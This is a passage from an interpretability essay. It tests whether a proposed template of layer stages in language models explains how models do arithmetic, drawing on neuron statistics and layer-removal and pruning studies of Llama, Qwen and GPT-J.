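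The operand transfer doesn't fit neatly into any of the stages. Detokenization moves information between tokens, but mostly between neighbours and in the early layers. Lad and colleagues describe feature engineering as refining features specific to tasks and entities. That would include copying an operand such as 25 from several tokens away only if the definition were broad enough to cover almost anything the middle layers do.

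The last two stages match some of the details better. In GPT-2 small, the last MLP favours a narrower range of years than the two before it, as expected from residual calibration. The heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B also resemble an ensemble, since many of them each add a little to the logits of plausible answers.

It is possible to say how well such neurons meet the formal definition. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if its effects on the logits of all tokens have high kurtosis (a few extreme values) and positive skew (the extremes are increases). Suppose a neuron raises a fraction $p$ of the tokens by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Then

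$$\text{skew}=\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-3$$

An ideal neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of 31 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Its skew is about 64 and its kurtosis about 4,100, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. It is clearly a prediction neuron, as is an ideal neuron for any other set of answers.

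If a neuron instead raises and lowers the logits of the 1,000 number tokens as a cosine with period 10, its kurtosis is still high, at about 190, but its skew is zero because the increases and decreases balance. By this definition it is neither a prediction neuron nor a suppression neuron, even if the model uses it to find the last digit. A count of prediction neurons could therefore miss much of the read-out that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Nobody has checked how many of the neurons that matter for arithmetic belong to either type.

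The word "ensembling" also suggests that neurons contribute independently, which the arithmetic evidence supports only in part. In GPT-2 small, the outputs of ten neurons add up to a rough greater-than pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, later layers use a sum that earlier layers have computed, so if the MLP in layer 18 gets that sum wrong, the later neurons can all promote the same wrong answer.

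### Can arithmetic spare the middle layers?

Lad and colleagues based the template partly on the finding that models tolerate the loss of a middle layer. Besides ordinary text, they used three benchmarks (HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA), none of which tests arithmetic. Other researchers have since removed layers from models that solve math problems.

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested the models on school-level word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH500) and factual questions (TriviaQA).

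| Model | Layers that mathematics needs most | Relative depth | Part of the layer that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.47 | attention and MLP |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 0.56 | almost only the MLP |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 0.82 | attention and MLP |

Removing one of these layers cut accuracy on the mathematical problems by 60% to 80%. On factual questions, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%. The same layers mattered in the base models and in versions trained further with instructions, with another model's outputs or with reinforcement learning.

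In Llama 3 8B, layer 15 is one of the two layers that move operands to the final token, and the MLP in layer 18 contains the 28 neurons that write the sum. Merin found that operands in Qwen2.5-7B keep affecting the answer from their own positions until layer 23. Nepal and colleagues were not looking for an arithmetic circuit, so the agreement between their results and these circuits is good evidence that the circuits matter outside short sums. Layer 16 of Llama 3 8B is an exception to this agreement, because blocking its attention hurts performance on most kinds of sum, but it does not stand out in the word problems.

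The altered models' mistakes suggest that calculation fails before planning does. One problem asks how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 15, Llama correctly set up the division 20/8 but gave 4 instead of 2.5, and later gave 96 instead of 8 for 480/60. Without layer 23, Qwen set up 120/0.4 but gave 2,400 instead of 300.

Accuracy on word problems exaggerates the difference between arithmetic and factual recall, because one wrong step can make the whole solution wrong. If a problem takes six calculations in a row, a drop in accuracy from 99% to 80% on each one lowers the chance of a fully correct solution from 94% to 26%. A trivia answer has far fewer steps that can go wrong.

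Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, avoided this problem with questions that have one-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 200 such questions. Accuracy and the probability of the right digit both dropped substantially when the missing layer was near the middle. Summaries of news articles mostly remained good, except when removing a layer damaged the model's writing in general. In Llama and Qwen, the removals that hurt mathematics most left the writing largely intact, so broken text does not explain the errors.

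These layers also serve tasks other than arithmetic, however. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen, the model also began to leave parentheses unbalanced in computer programs. The layer may serve several tasks that need one exact token, unlike summarization, where many different words would do. Mistral 7B showed its sharp drops at other depths, so a layer's position alone does not predict whether removing it will harm mathematical performance.

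Removing several layers at once tests more directly whether arithmetic depends on layers that general text doesn't need. Shrestha and colleagues used a common rule, which removes the layers that change the residual stream's direction least on ordinary text. After they removed a quarter of the layers from three models, average accuracy on the one-digit questions fell to 29%, compared with about 10% for guessing a digit at random. Retraining helped, but Llama reached only 50%, compared with 60% originally. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the retrained Llama recovered about 91% of its original performance.

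A published version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed did worse still. Its developers had removed the contiguous block of layers that reduced accuracy least, then trained the model on about 94 billion more tokens. Accuracy on the same questions fell from 58% to 13%, barely above guessing, and further training by Shrestha and colleagues did not restore the ability. This model differs from their own in several ways, and they treat it only as supporting evidence.

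The contrast is smaller when the mathematics is multiple-choice. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MathQA. Accuracy fell when early or middle layers were removed, a wider range of layers than on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But the largest drop was 6 to 8 points, depending on how the answers were scored. The drop may have been small because a model can choose the right option from an approximate result, or because the model had less accuracy to lose.

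These results are consistent with the measurements by Lad and colleagues. If one token in 200 is the result of a calculation, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy on ordinary text. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averages over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. A robust average therefore doesn't show that every task can do without the middle layers.

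Arithmetic may be fragile in Llama because so few layers transfer the operands. Later layers can compensate for a missing layer if the same information reaches them another way. But in Llama only layers 15 and 16 bring in operands, and different heads fetch different ones, so later layers have little means of recovering what is lost when layer 15 is removed. GPT-J spreads the transfer over about eight layers, so it should depend less on any one of them. Deleting GPT-J's layers one at a time during simple sums would test this.

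### What result would refute the template?

On a generous reading, the template describes how models tend to process text on average, not the steps of a particular task. Early layers assemble tokens, middle layers identify the relevant information, and later layers increasingly determine the output. Every arithmetic circuit in the first table is compatible with that description. Llama 3 8B even switches from gathering operands to producing a result at the expected depth. On this reading, Gemma's late transfer is an ordinary deviation from the average.

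Such a reading rules out very little. It allows operands to arrive at a depth of 0.38 or 0.67, and the answer to form before or after attention moves it. The steps at the final token would come in the same order whether or not the reading is correct. The arithmetic evidence sharply tests only one of its predictions, that models can do without a middle layer. That prediction holds for average text but fails for sums in Llama.

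A fair test would use ordinary text without numbers to find the depths at which entropy starts to fall and prediction neurons appear in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. It would then compare those depths with the depths at which operands reach the final token when the same models do arithmetic. If both markers appear near a relative depth of 0.5 in all three models, while the operands arrive at about 0.5 in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and later still in Qwen, the stages do not govern where arithmetic happens. If the markers shift along with the operands, the stages will have predicted differences in where operands arrive that the architecture does not force.

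GPT-J allows a similar test because its MLPs switch from building the sum to writing logits at layer 19. If the stages describe what the layers do, the density of prediction neurons and the fall in entropy on arithmetic prompts should also change there. A change at layer 14, the midpoint, would mean that GPT-J is still building the sum in layers where, according to the template, it should be choosing among candidate answers.
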